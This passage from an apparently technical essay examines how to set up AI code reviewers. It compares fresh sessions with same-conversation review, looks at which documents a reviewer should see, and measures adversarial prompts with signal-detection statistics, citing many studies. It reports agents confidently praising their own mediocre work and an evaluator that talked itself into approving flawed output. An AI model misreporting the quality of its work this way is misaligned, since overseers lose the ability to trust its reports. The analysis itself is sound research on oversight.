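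The same model then reviewed all 30 samples under four conditions, three times each, for a total of 360 reviews. A program compared the findings with the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A reviewer with 50% precision and 40% recall has an F1 of 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a reviewer can't get a high score by objecting to everything. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the results.

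The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported an F1 of 28.6% for the new session and 24.5% for a single review in the original conversation. It called the difference significant based on a test of the first run alone. In October 2026, Song published a re-analysis after auditing the records. In one of the three same-conversation runs, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Unable to confirm that a model had written them, Song excluded the run. Its F1 was 19.4%, and without it the same-conversation average rose to 27.1%. The table omits this run.

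| Condition | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The sample | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Same conversation | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Sub-agent | The original request and the sample | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Same conversation, second pass | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

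The remaining gap of 1.5 points is not significant (p = 0.26). With the doubtful run included, the gap is significant (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple comparisons), so the original conclusion depended on records that nobody can verify. The new session's F1 was 37.2% in its first run, but only 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. The two remaining same-conversation runs scored 25.7% and 28.6%. Only the second pass in the same conversation, a form of repeated review, did significantly worse than the new session.

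Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because the reviewer in the new session could not see the request, unlike the reviewer in the original conversation. The sub-agent had the request without the conversation, and it scored lower than both. The same-conversation reviews were also in Korean, while the new-session reviews were mostly in English. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

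A larger problem is that the model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no argument for them. If that conversation still held the clean version, the reviewer also had something correct to compare with, but Song has no record of exactly what those sessions received. The results therefore neither demonstrate nor rule out a larger benefit for mistakes the writer actually made.

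### Less leniency, but no new knowledge?

These studies can be read as showing that a fresh session removes leniency but adds no knowledge. If so, it should help only with bugs that the model would recognise in someone else's code. In the earlier example, nine in ten of the writer's bugs were day-count errors. A fresh session that halved the misses on pagination but left those on day counts unchanged would cut the conditional miss rate only from 74% to 73%.

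Tsui's data on natural errors fit this reading. When models were shown errors they had made and left uncorrected, but as if the errors came from outside, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught in their own output, since a model may also miss errors in a user's message that it is able to detect. The tasks were mathematics and factual questions, so the figures may not carry over to code. But they are much smaller than the 64.5% blind spot, which was measured on errors that Tsui or others had chosen.

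In Song's experiment, reviews in the new session and in the original conversation shared 59.9% of the planted errors that either one found. This is within the 52–62% range given earlier for repeated reviews by one model, so changing the session had no more effect on which errors the model found than repeating the same review did.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with leniency. A lenient reviewer should report less, but in Song's experiment the same-conversation reviewer made more comments per sample than the fresh session (5.6 against 4.5), and more of them were wrong. A fresh session might also help for a reason unrelated to leniency. *Cross-Context Review* cites research showing that models use long texts less reliably, so a reviewer with 50,000 tokens of history may overlook more. None of these experiments separates this effect from the others.

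A fresh session also doesn't remove all of a reviewer's leniency. In Anthropic's 2026 guidance on building applications with separate agents for planning, writing and evaluation, Prithvi Rajasekaran (named as the author by InfoQ, 2026) reports that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and calls a separate evaluator "a strong lever" against this. But the evaluator was still generous to work by language models, and in early runs it found real problems, then talked itself into approving the work anyway. It graded reasonably only after several rounds in which Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the writer critical of its own work. This is one engineer's experience, without a controlled comparison. The full system produced a working game where a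 single agent had failed, but it also had a planner and cost more than 20 times as much.

A second session can add something even when it uses the same weights. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, a system that uses the writer's model to check the writer's patches. In one step, the model sees the patch and the record of the writer's work, but not the original issue, and must infer what problem the patch solves. RETRACE then compares that inference with the real issue. Applied to the working-days function, this step might produce "count working days, including the last", which would expose the bug if the issue stated the firm's rule. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, RETRACE raised the share that GPT-5-mini solved by 7 points, to 63.2%, and the share that MiniMax-2.5 solved by 3.6 points, to 79.4%. RETRACE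 changes the question the model answers as well as its starting point, so these gains don't show what a fresh session alone would achieve.

A reviewer that sees only the code may lack the information it needs to find errors. In a small test in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that saw only the patches accepted all nine that were missing something necessary. The model was weak, but leniency towards its own work could not explain the result because it had not written the patches.

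No independent study appears to have repeated Song's comparison using bugs that the writing model made naturally. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that a fresh session protects a team from a bias that can be large when a model rates its own patches, but has a small or unknown effect on the number of bugs found.

### How the writer's view gets back in

A new session can still inherit the writer's errors through the text loaded into it, most directly through a brief that the writer composes. Suppose the writer misreads the requirements and thinks a function should count both the start and end dates. If it then tells a sub-agent to "check that the function correctly counts both the start and end dates", the sub-agent will find that it does. The brief has passed on the misreading, even though the sub-agent has seen none of the original conversation.

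One remedy is to take the reviewer's instructions from a file that the writer can't edit. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a system at GA technologies that runs review sub-agents from inside the developer's own coding agent. One sub-agent works from the source code alone, and another selects from a set of stored rules. Fixed instructions like these give the writer less opportunity to steer the review, provided the coding agent doesn't add its own message to them.

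Agreements between the agents can also carry errors into the review. In Rajasekaran's system, the writer proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator negotiated with it until they agreed on a "contract". The evaluator then tested the application against that contract. This caught many departures from the plan, but if both agents accept a wrong reading of the request at the start, the evaluator will test the application against that wrong reading.

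Shared memory is less visible. Many coding agents keep a file of project notes and load it at the start of every session. If the writer has recorded that "date ranges in this project include both ends", every new reviewer will load that note and may treat it as the firm's rule. Access to files creates a similar risk. Some reviews in Song's experiment ran through a coding agent that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so the agent might have been able to open the list of planted errors, although none of its findings mentions the list.

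Summaries also preserve part of the old conversation. When a conversation becomes too long, many agents compact it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. Anthropic's guidance distinguishes this from a reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a handoff document. It recommends resets to keep some models on task, not for independent review, and the new agent still gets the previous agent's account of its work from the handoff document.

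The writer's history isn't always harmful, however. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave separate review agents the complete record of how a coding agent had produced its change. The reviewers reported 25.9% of the problems on a reference list, compared with 23.0% when they had only the change and the repository. Results improved in only four of six set-ups, and a model had written the reference list. Still, a separate reviewer can apparently use the history as evidence, for example by checking a claim that the writer never tested. The danger is greater when a reviewer receives the writer's conclusions as instructions or as facts about the project.

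The with-and-without comparison described earlier for the writer's account also works for a brief, a notes file or a summary. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) sets out a similar test for factual questions. A simulated user repeatedly insists on a wrong answer, and the researchers then delete or summarise the exchange, or tell the model to ignore it. If the model favours the wrong answer more than it does in a clean conversation, the exchange is still affecting it. In code review, each side of the comparison needs several runs, since the new session's F1 in Song's experiment varied by 13.5 points on identical material.

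## Choosing which documents the reviewer sees

A reviewer in a fresh session has only the documents someone gives it. If it sees only the working-days function, it can't learn that the firm doesn't charge for the return day. If it also sees the pull request's description, it reads that the function counts "from start to end, inclusive, as requested", which presents the writer's mistake as a fact.

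### The author's account and the specification

A team can distinguish the writer's account from the specification by asking whether a document would repeat the writer's mistake if the writer had misread the task. A docstring the writer composed probably would, but one copied from the firm's billing rules would not, even though it sits in the same place in the file.

Zietsman came across this distinction by accident. The functions in the experiment on trade conventions at first had docstrings that stated the convention correctly while the code broke it. The reviewer could find the bugs by comparing the two, so Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral descriptions and restarted the experiment. Zietsman concluded that a docstring that states the convention is a specification, which is true if somebody who knows the convention wrote it. But an AI that has misread its task will usually write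 a docstring that agrees with its code, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

| Document | Reason to give it | Reason to withhold or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's stated reasoning | Shows what the writer assumed and didn't check | Argues for the writer's reading of the task |
| Change description | Gives the purpose and scope of the change | States the writer's reading as fact |
| Code comments | Explain choices that the code leaves unclear | Put the writer's reading beside the relevant lines |
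| Original request | The writer had no part in it | May be ambiguous |
| Human-approved specification | Can settle what the code should do | May be wrong, or may be the writer's own draft |
| Surrounding repository | Shows how other code uses the function | May distract, or repeat the same mistake elsewhere |
| Project history | Records earlier decisions and bugs | Contains earlier accounts by the same writer |

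### Does a reviewer without a specification compare code with itself?

Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that AI review is circular unless something outside the code establishes what the code should do. A reviewer that sees only the code has to infer the intention from it. If the code is wrong but coherent, the inferred intention will match it and the code will pass review. A reviewer from another company has the same problem if it also sees only the code. Zietsman therefore treats a different model as a way to make errors less correlated, and a specification as a way to remove the circularity.

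Zietsman offers this as one of three hypotheses. Another is that precise, runnable specifications turn an open-ended problem into one that analysis can settle. The last is that such specifications can't catch a limited group of defects, and that AI review should focus on some of these, such as code that drifts from an unwritten design.

Zietsman's own experiments only partly support the circularity argument. In the last one, four reviewers each examined five functions five times without a specification, and each function broke a rule of some trade. The reviewers found the bugs in 57 of the 100 reviews, but they should have found almost none if they had only the code to go on. For example, three of the four always noticed an error in the check on ships' identification numbers. They must have known the rule from training or inferred it from clues in the code. One function contained such a clue,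 an unused import. After Zietsman removed it, one reviewer found the bug in only two runs out of five, down from all five.

The argument is strongest where the model doesn't know the rule or has it wrong. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in every run, but Claude said in every run that the swapped values were the official ones. A written rule would have contradicted Claude. The hire firm's billing rule is an even harder case, because no public text contains it. Zietsman points out that a public experiment can't test a rule that nobody has published.

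A reviewer without a specification compares the code with what it already knows, much of which it shares with the writer. It is uncertain how much a written specification improves on this. Zietsman compared reviewers that had no specification with tests derived from one, but did not test the same reviewers with the specification. Zietsman also cites an industrial study in which basing reviews on human-written specifications raised developers' adoption of the suggestions by 90.9%, but adoption doesn't show whether the reviewers detected more errors.

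*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gives models the requirement along with a short function that is either correct or contains a known bug. On the two larger sets of problems, three commercial models limited to yes-or-no answers accepted 2–10% of the buggy functions and rejected 26–59% of the correct ones. The study also classified 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct code. The model had misread the requirement in 11.7% of them and added a requirement of its own in 14.1%. Some of these may be reasonable readings of a loosely worded task, since the study treats one reference solution as correct even where others might be valid. The study didn't test models without the requirement, so it can't show how many bugs the requirement helped to expose.

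### When the specification is ambiguous

The request to count the working days "between" two dates exists independently of the code, but it doesn't settle whether the return day counts. Suppose a model takes the inclusive reading in 80% of sessions, and a fresh session with the same model reviews the code against the same request. If the reviewer objects whenever its reading differs from the writer's, and the two sessions choose their readings independently, then 100 tasks would turn out like this:

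| | Reviewer counts the return day | Reviewer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Writer counts the return day (wrong) | 64 shared misses | 16 bugs found |
| Writer leaves it out (right) | 16 false alarms | 4 correct functions accepted |

The reviewer misses 80% of the bugs, and half of its 32 objections are wrong. Half would be wrong however strongly the model favoured the inclusive reading. If the writer and reviewer each take the wrong reading with probability p, the chance that the code is wrong and the reviewer objects is p(1 − p), and the chance that the code is correct and the reviewer objects is the same. An objection therefore shows that the request has two readings, but not which one is right. A reviewer that rewrote the code to fit its own reading would break as many functions as it repaired.

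Only the firm knows which reading it meant, so the reviewer should rephrase such an objection as a question. *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025) found that language models were good at writing clarifying questions about requests to open-source projects and at detecting lexical and syntactic ambiguity, where a word has two meanings or a sentence has two structures. They struggled with semantic and pragmatic ambiguity, which requires more understanding of context. "Between" is a borderline case, because the word has two senses but the sentence reads naturally and only the firm's practice settles which sense is right. Before the reviewer judges the code, a team could ask it to list every point on which the request permits two behaviours, but the team shouldn't expect a complete list.

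The firm's answer is most useful with an example, such as "Monday 5 October to Friday 9 October 2026 is four days", which a manager can check in seconds. In a BMW study that Zietsman cites, a model drafts the specification, and practitioners reported often saving a full developer-day per feature. Examples matter more when a model does the drafting, because the human approves a text instead of writing one. If the writer drafts "counts working days between the dates, inclusive" and a busy manager approves it, the document looks like a specification but contains the writer's misreading. It is safer for the manager to approve the examples before the writer starts.

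A clear specification may also describe something that users don't want. Zietsman treats this as a separate class of defect because checking code against the specification won't reveal it. Finding it takes feedback from users.

### What happened when reviewers lost the request

In the experiment with 150 planted errors, Song had three models review every sample both with and without the original request. All three came from different developers than the writer model's.

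| Reviewer | Precision, with → without | Recall, with → without | F1, with → without | Change in F1 | Change if failed sessions score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% → 27.5% | 38.4% → 39.8% | 32.3% → 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% → 29.2% | 24.9% → 29.3% | 26.8% → 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% → 34.2% | 20.0% → 23.9% | 24.0% → 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

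Song suggests that a reviewer without the requirements has to judge the work on its merits instead of checking it against a list. The figures fit that explanation loosely, since all three models found slightly more errors without the request. But Song did not test whether the changes were significant, and most of Flash's gain disappears if its failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

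The averages also combine code with other material, and the results for the two differed. Without the request, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code but rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. This suggests that the request helps with code, although the writer's own model scored 40.7% on code when it reviewed in a new session without the request, higher than any of the three other models scored with or without it. Each figure for code comes from only ten samples.

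None of this is a good reason to withhold the request from a code reviewer. None of Song's five types of planted error was a misreading of the request. They included contradictions and factual mistakes, many of which a reviewer can recognise without knowing what the user asked for. But in the working-days example, the reviewer can't identify the bug unless it knows the firm's rule.

### The writer's reasoning, description and comments

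Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that a change description can sway an AI reviewer's judgement, and that removing descriptions restored detection in the affected cases. It is less clear how much an honest but mistaken description would matter.

There is also evidence for keeping the account. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a programming problem without running the code. The judges saw the full responses, the code with its comments, or the code alone, and they did better when they saw the comments and reasoning. However, choosing between two answers is easier than reviewing one, because the judge knows that exactly one is right, and the reasoning behind one can expose a mistake in the other. The judges also had detailed problem statements, while a reviewer of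 a single pull request has only one account and often a vague request. Luo and colleagues' reviewers did judge single changes, though, and they still reported slightly more problems when they had the full record of the writer's work.

Human reviewers face a similar choice. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, built a prototype that led reviewers through the code author's comments on a change before they began their own review. All three people in a usability test used the guide, and none skipped a change. The researchers noted that the guide could bias reviewers' comments, but they did not measure whether it did.

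Code comments need separate treatment because the reviewer must approve them along with the code. A comment such as "end date included by policy" will mislead the next programmer if no such policy exists. A script can strip comments and docstrings for a first reading, then restore them so the reviewer can check them against the specification.

### The repository and its history

A reviewer that sees only a function can't always tell whether it has a bug, because that can depend on the surrounding code. If the invoicing code subtracts one from the result of the working-days function before multiplying by the daily rate, the firm charges correctly for a hire from Monday to Friday. Changing `<=` to `<` in the function would then make that invoice a day short.

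Adding context has nevertheless made some reviewers worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests and compared their comments with human reviewers' comments. The smallest prompt contained the change and a short summary of it. The next added related code, and the largest also added outlines of the tests. With the smallest prompt, the models found 21–31% of the issues that humans had raised. On a score that rewards these findings and penalises invented ones, the models averaged 0.147 with the smallest prompt, 0.110 with the next and 0.105 with the largest. All eight scored lower with either larger prompt than with the smallest. Some models' scores fell especially steeply on issues that depend on surrounding code, where the extra material should have helped most.

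Kumar concludes that models can't direct their attention properly when changed and unchanged code appear together, and recommends showing only the change. But the largest prompt had just 2,500 tokens, and Kumar aimed to devote 40% of it to the changed code. The typical pull request in the full collection added 158 lines, so the extra material may have pushed out part of the change. The human comments also don't list every fault, so a reviewer that used the context to find a bug the humans had missed got no credit.

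Other studies found that context helped. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) combined the findings of a run with added context and a run without it. When both runs lacked the added context, its main score fell by about 3 points, so the benefit did not come only from reviewing twice. *LAURA* (2025) found that removing any of its system's three components made the reviews worse, and that retrieved examples of past reviews contributed least. It rated the quality of comments, not the number of bugs found.

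These studies used text chosen in advance, whereas a coding agent can search the repository as needed. It seems sensible to give the reviewer the change first and let it look up the function's callers, but none of these experiments tested that.

Access to the repository also makes it harder to withhold documents from the reviewer. In Zietsman's experiment, the Gemini command-line tool read the specification files on the computer before it answered, so Zietsman had to repeat the run in a sandbox. A reviewer that can search the project's history can find the writer's commit message, even if the team leaves the description out of the prompt. For the first reading, the team would need to give the reviewer a copy of the files without that history.

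The history is still worth consulting later. If the firm's manager decided in an old discussion that return days are free, that decision is as good as a specification. An earlier function by the same writer is much weaker evidence, because if the writer misread "between" in three earlier functions, the mistake will look like a house convention. The reviewer therefore needs to know who made each decision, and the instructions should rank a human's recorded decision above any number of examples in the code.

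### Reading the documents in order

A team can withhold a document at first and show it later. In a two-pass review, the reviewer first reads only the code and states what it does, including how it handles unusual inputs. The reviewer then compares that statement with the specification, and reads the author's account last.

For the working-days function, the first pass should produce something like this: "Counts Mondays to Fridays from start to end, including both dates. Returns 1 if both dates are the same weekday, and 0 if the end date comes first. Counts public holidays as working days." The second pass compares this with the firm's rule that the collection day counts and the return day doesn't. This shows that the function wrongly counts the return day. But the rule is unclear for equipment returned on the day it was collected, because that day is both the collection day and the return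 day. Changing `<=` to `<` would make such hires free, which the firm may not want. The rule also doesn't cover public holidays, so the reviewer should report the bug and ask the firm about both cases.

When the reviewer reads the description, it can treat each statement as a claim to check. One such claim is that the writer counted both dates "as requested", but the request contains no such instruction. The team should save the findings from the second pass before it gives the reviewer the description, and should let the reviewer withdraw a finding only if it can point to support in the code or the specification. Otherwise the reviewer may dismiss a real problem it has already found, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did.

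The reviewer must describe the code before it receives the author's account. If all the documents are in one prompt, the model can draw on that account while it writes its first description, regardless of the instructions. A script can send the documents in stages, or one session can describe the code and another can compare the description with the specification. The first step can still fail, because the model may guess what the code does from the name `working_days_between` instead of tracing the loop.

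No study appears to have tested the whole procedure. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) comes closest. It tests a prompt that asks a model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two point by point. Three models accepted more correct code with this prompt than when simply asked whether the code met the requirement, in seven of nine combinations of model and problem set. GPT-4o improved most on one set, from accepting 52% of correct code to 85%, while Gemini got worse on one set, from 67% to 63%.

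But Jin and Chen measured only how often the models accepted correct programs. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so the results show fewer false alarms but don't measure missed bugs. The model also saw the requirement before it described the code, and it was given no explanation from the code's author, so the study didn't test the effect of showing that explanation later. Their follow-up study added buggy code but tested a different remedy.

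RETRACE comes closer in one respect, because it starts from the patch and consults the real issue later, but it also reads the record of the writer's work at the start. Testing whether the order matters would require giving the same reviewer the same documents both all at once and in stages, using bugs the writer made naturally, and counting both the bugs it finds and its false alarms.

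## Telling the reviewer to look for faults

A reviewer with a fresh session and suitable documents still needs instructions. A team can ask it a neutral question, such as whether the change fulfills the request. Or the team can use adversarial framing, which means telling the reviewer to assume that faults exist and to find them. This takes little effort and usually produces more findings. The extra findings may include bugs the reviewer would otherwise have missed, or they may only be doubts it would otherwise not have reported.

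### Forms of adversarial framing

| Form | Sample instruction | How it might reveal a new bug |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a bug | "This change contains at least one bug. Find it." | The reviewer may read more closely |
| Specialist role | "You are a concurrency specialist. Look for data that two threads can change at once." | The reviewer may check for a kind of fault it would have ignored |
| Breaking input | "Give an input for which this function returns the wrong result, and state the right result." | The reviewer has to trace particular cases |
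| Refuting agent | "Another reviewer reports that this loop counts one day too many. Try to show that the report is wrong." | It can't, because it examines only faults that someone has already reported |

Telling a reviewer to assume there is a bug gives it no information about the code. With the working-days function, the instruction might well lead the reviewer to object to `<=`, because a loop comparison is an obvious thing to suspect. But the reviewer would probably object to the same `<=` in code for a firm that does charge for the return day. It would catch the bug without being any better at telling the two cases apart.

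A specialist role usually combines a persona with a list of things to check. A security specialist looks for unchecked input, and a specialist in numerical error looks for rounding and overflow. The list may help even if the persona doesn't.

Asking for an input that breaks the code discourages vague complaints, because the reviewer has to give an example that somebody can run. But the reviewer also has to know the right result, and a reviewer that also counts both end dates will find nothing wrong with the working-days function.

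### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to detect faults separately from its willingness to report them. It assumes that the reviewer judges how suspicious each change looks and flags every change above some threshold. Discrimination is how well those judgments separate faulty changes from sound ones. Lowering the threshold catches more bugs and raises more false alarms, even if the reviewer understands the code no better.

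Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A neutral reviewer flags 50 of the faulty changes and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so its hit rate H is 50% and its false-alarm rate F is 10%. An adversarial reviewer flags 65 faulty changes and 270 sound ones, so its rates are 65% and 30%. The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28, the neutral reviewer's d′ is 1.28. The adversarial reviewer's is 0.39 − (−0.52), or 0.91. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the threshold. A lower c means the reviewer flags more readily.

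| | Neutral | Adversarial | Neutral with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged, of 100 | 50 | 65 | 78 |
| Sound changes flagged, of 900 | 90 | 270 | 270 |
| Precision | 36% | 19% | 22% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| c | 0.64 | 0.07 | −0.12 |

The adversarial reviewer catches 15 more bugs than the neutral one, but it is worse at distinguishing faulty changes from sound ones. If the neutral reviewer flagged more changes but still distinguished them as well as it does now, it would catch 78 bugs with the same number of false alarms as the adversarial reviewer (last column).

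A fair test of adversarial framing therefore compares conditional miss rates at equal false-alarm rates. In the example, the adversarial reviewer has a lower raw miss rate than the neutral one (35% against 50%), but it does worse when their false-alarm rates are equal. If both had a false-alarm rate of 30%, the neutral reviewer would miss 22% and the adversarial reviewer 35%. At 10%, the neutral reviewer would miss 50% and the adversarial reviewer about 64%.

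A team can run the test by asking each reviewer to score how likely each change is to be faulty, then choosing cut-offs that flag the same share of sound changes. This works only if the scores carry some information. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of faulty and sound changes vary equally. If they don't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a model that allows unequal variation, and reporting the threshold as well as AUROC, because two models with the same AUROC can have very different thresholds.

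Some evidence suggests that instructions mostly affect the threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to identify AI-written texts, and the prompt gave the share of such texts as either 20% or 80%. The higher figure made models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure the prompt gave. On average, the threshold (criterion) moved by 1.19, while discriminability (d′) changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in refusals of unsafe requests. Documents may also move the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a longer record of how work was done makes AI overseers more likely to reject the work, because they have more steps to verify. None of these papers is about finding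 bugs, but studies of code review suggest the same pattern.

### Rejecting correct code

Some of Jin and Chen's prompts in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* invited the models to find a bug, though none told them to assume there was one. The simplest prompt asked whether the code met the requirement and allowed only a yes or no. The next also asked for an explanation. The fullest asked the model to explain and repair anything it rejected. The table compares the simplest and fullest prompts on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The values of d′ come from applying the formula above to the published error rates.

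| Model and problems | Buggy code accepted | Correct code rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 2.4% → 0% | 26% → 73% | 2.61 → not defined |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26% → 36% | 2.61 → 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 6.6% → 5.4% | 59% → 62% | 1.29 → 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 8.5% → 5.5% | 26% → 34% | 2.03 → 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 10.3% → 7.7% | 35% → 40% | 1.66 → 1.69 |

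In three of the five rows, d′ hardly changes, so the fullest prompt caught more bugs there only by making the model more likely to reject code in general. Claude's improvement on HumanEval comes from accepting one buggy function instead of four, a difference too small to mean much.

GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval's 164 pairs of functions, it went from accepting four buggy functions to none, and from rejecting 43 correct functions to 120. Asking for an explanation had already stopped it from accepting any buggy functions, so also asking for a repair could not reduce that number further, and it led to about 24 more false rejections. Jin and Chen found the same tendency in their earlier paper, but there GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval solutions with the simplest prompt and 89% with the fullest. The exact rates clearly depend on details of the set-up.

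Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code were claims of a logic error, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 13% were claims of a boundary error, such as `<` where the code needed `<=`. The working-days function has this kind of mistake, so a reviewer that suspects every boundary would get credit for finding it.

Some correct rejections were also less useful because the reviewer misidentified the bug. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o's explanations for rejecting buggy HumanEval code described the right symptom 98% of the time but the right type of bug only 59%. These figures are approximate because another AI model graded the explanations. Still, if a bug counts as found only when the reviewer identifies it, rejection rates overstate how many bugs these reviewers found.

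Jin and Chen tried several remedies, including a prompt that made the model list the conditions in the requirement, then mark each as satisfied or not. With this prompt, models accepted more correct code in seven of nine combinations of model and problem set, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate on MBPP fell from 64% to 48%. Again, the experiment measured only false alarms. The later study ran the original code and the model's proposed repair against tests, and overturned the rejection if the repair didn't improve the results. On HumanEval this cut the average rate of false rejection from 55% to 16%, but most models accepted slightly more buggy code.

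### Personas and lists of faults

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of personas. It used 48 backtests, which are programs that estimate how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Each had a planted flaw and was paired with a clean version that differed in one detail. DeepSeek V4 Flash audited all 96 programs under several prompts.

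| Prompt | Flawed code detected, of 48 | Clean code flagged, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| No list of flaws | 35 | 45 |
| With a list of eight kinds of flaw | 48 | 10 |
| List, plus a statement that clean code is common | 48 | 0 |
| The same, in the role of a sceptical reviewer | 48 | 5 |
| The same, in the role of a risk manager | 46 | 6 |

The sceptical persona added five false alarms. It couldn't have found more flaws, because the model already found all of them without it, so the experiment could show a drawback of scepticism but not a benefit. The difference between five false alarms and none is also small enough to be chance. The risk manager found fewer flaws and raised more false alarms than the sceptical persona.

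The list of flaws had a much larger effect. Without it, the model found only one of six cases in which the program prepared its data using information from the whole period, including the future. With the list, it found all six. The model could evidently recognize this flaw but didn't check for it unprompted. However, the list made the task easier than real review, because it named exactly the kinds of flaw that Ulesov and colleagues had planted.

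Telling the reviewer that clean code is common is nearly the opposite of telling it to assume a bug, and here it removed all ten remaining false alarms without losing a detection. Another model, GPT-4o mini, still flagged 38 of the 48 clean programs under the same prompt. Even when the models reported confidence above 85%, 35% of their judgements on clean items were false alarms, so such scores may be unreliable for equalising false-alarm rates.

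Other studies change several things at once. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models search a real codebase for security vulnerabilities. The minimal prompt contained only a request to find vulnerabilities, while a longer one added a role, a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false positives. All four models found more vulnerabilities with the longer prompt, and the share of false reports fell for three of them. Composer 2.5, for example, rose from 72.5 confirmed vulnerabilities per run to 91.5, and its share of false reports fell from 18% to 11%. The exception was GLM-5.1, whose confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 30.5 to 71.5 but whose share of false reports also rose, from 13% to 28%.

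A threshold shift alone cannot explain gains this large, at least in the three models whose false reports fell. But the role, and even the prompt as a whole, may have contributed nothing. Runs with the longer prompt cost about three times as much for Composer and five times as much for GLM-5.1. When Galea Curmi and Wilde added extra context to the same prompt, the runs cost much less and found fewer vulnerabilities, so the original gains may have come largely from longer searches.

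*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) also compares prompts that differ in more than one way. The prompt with a broader task and worked examples of vulnerabilities produced more findings than a narrower, stricter one, and the paper attributes the increase to both the scope and the examples.

A blog experiment by clementzach in August 2026 varied only the persona. Two inexpensive models reviewed solutions to short Python problems, either as a cautious, thorough coder or as a creative one with less regard for rules. The creative reviewer's odds of detecting a bug were about 19% higher than those of the thorough reviewer, the persona most people would choose. This was roughly half the effect of using a different model from the writer. The persona made no difference to how many programs were still wrong after repair. The post reports that reviewers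 found 12% of bugs, but its statistical model implies about 30%, so the results need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Agents that try to refute findings

A refuting agent can't find a bug that the first reviewer missed, but it can make a low threshold practical by dismissing false findings. Suppose the adversarial reviewer in the earlier example passes its 65 real findings and 270 false ones to a refuter, which dismisses 20% of the real findings and 80% of the false ones. The pair would report 52 bugs and 54 false alarms, which is better on both counts than the neutral reviewer's 50 and 90. This depends on the refuter dismissing a much larger share of the false findings than of the real ones.

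Galea Curmi and Wilde measured something similar. After each search, the same model checked its own findings in a separate session, with a prompt that let it confirm or reject them. Across 24 configurations, the models explicitly rejected 1,232 findings, of which a later review judged 680 to be real and 541 false. Many of the real ones were duplicates of findings the models had kept. After removing duplicates, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, about a tenth of the total. The check was useful, but a model asked to refute its own findings can discard real bugs as well as false alarms.

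*OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a more cautious filter, which drops a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it. Versions of the system had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%. Some versions of Claude Code found more bugs, with a recall of 23–29%, but had a precision of only 7–8%. The paper attributes the higher precision to the filter. However, the systems also differed in other ways, and a higher threshold would be expected to lower recall.

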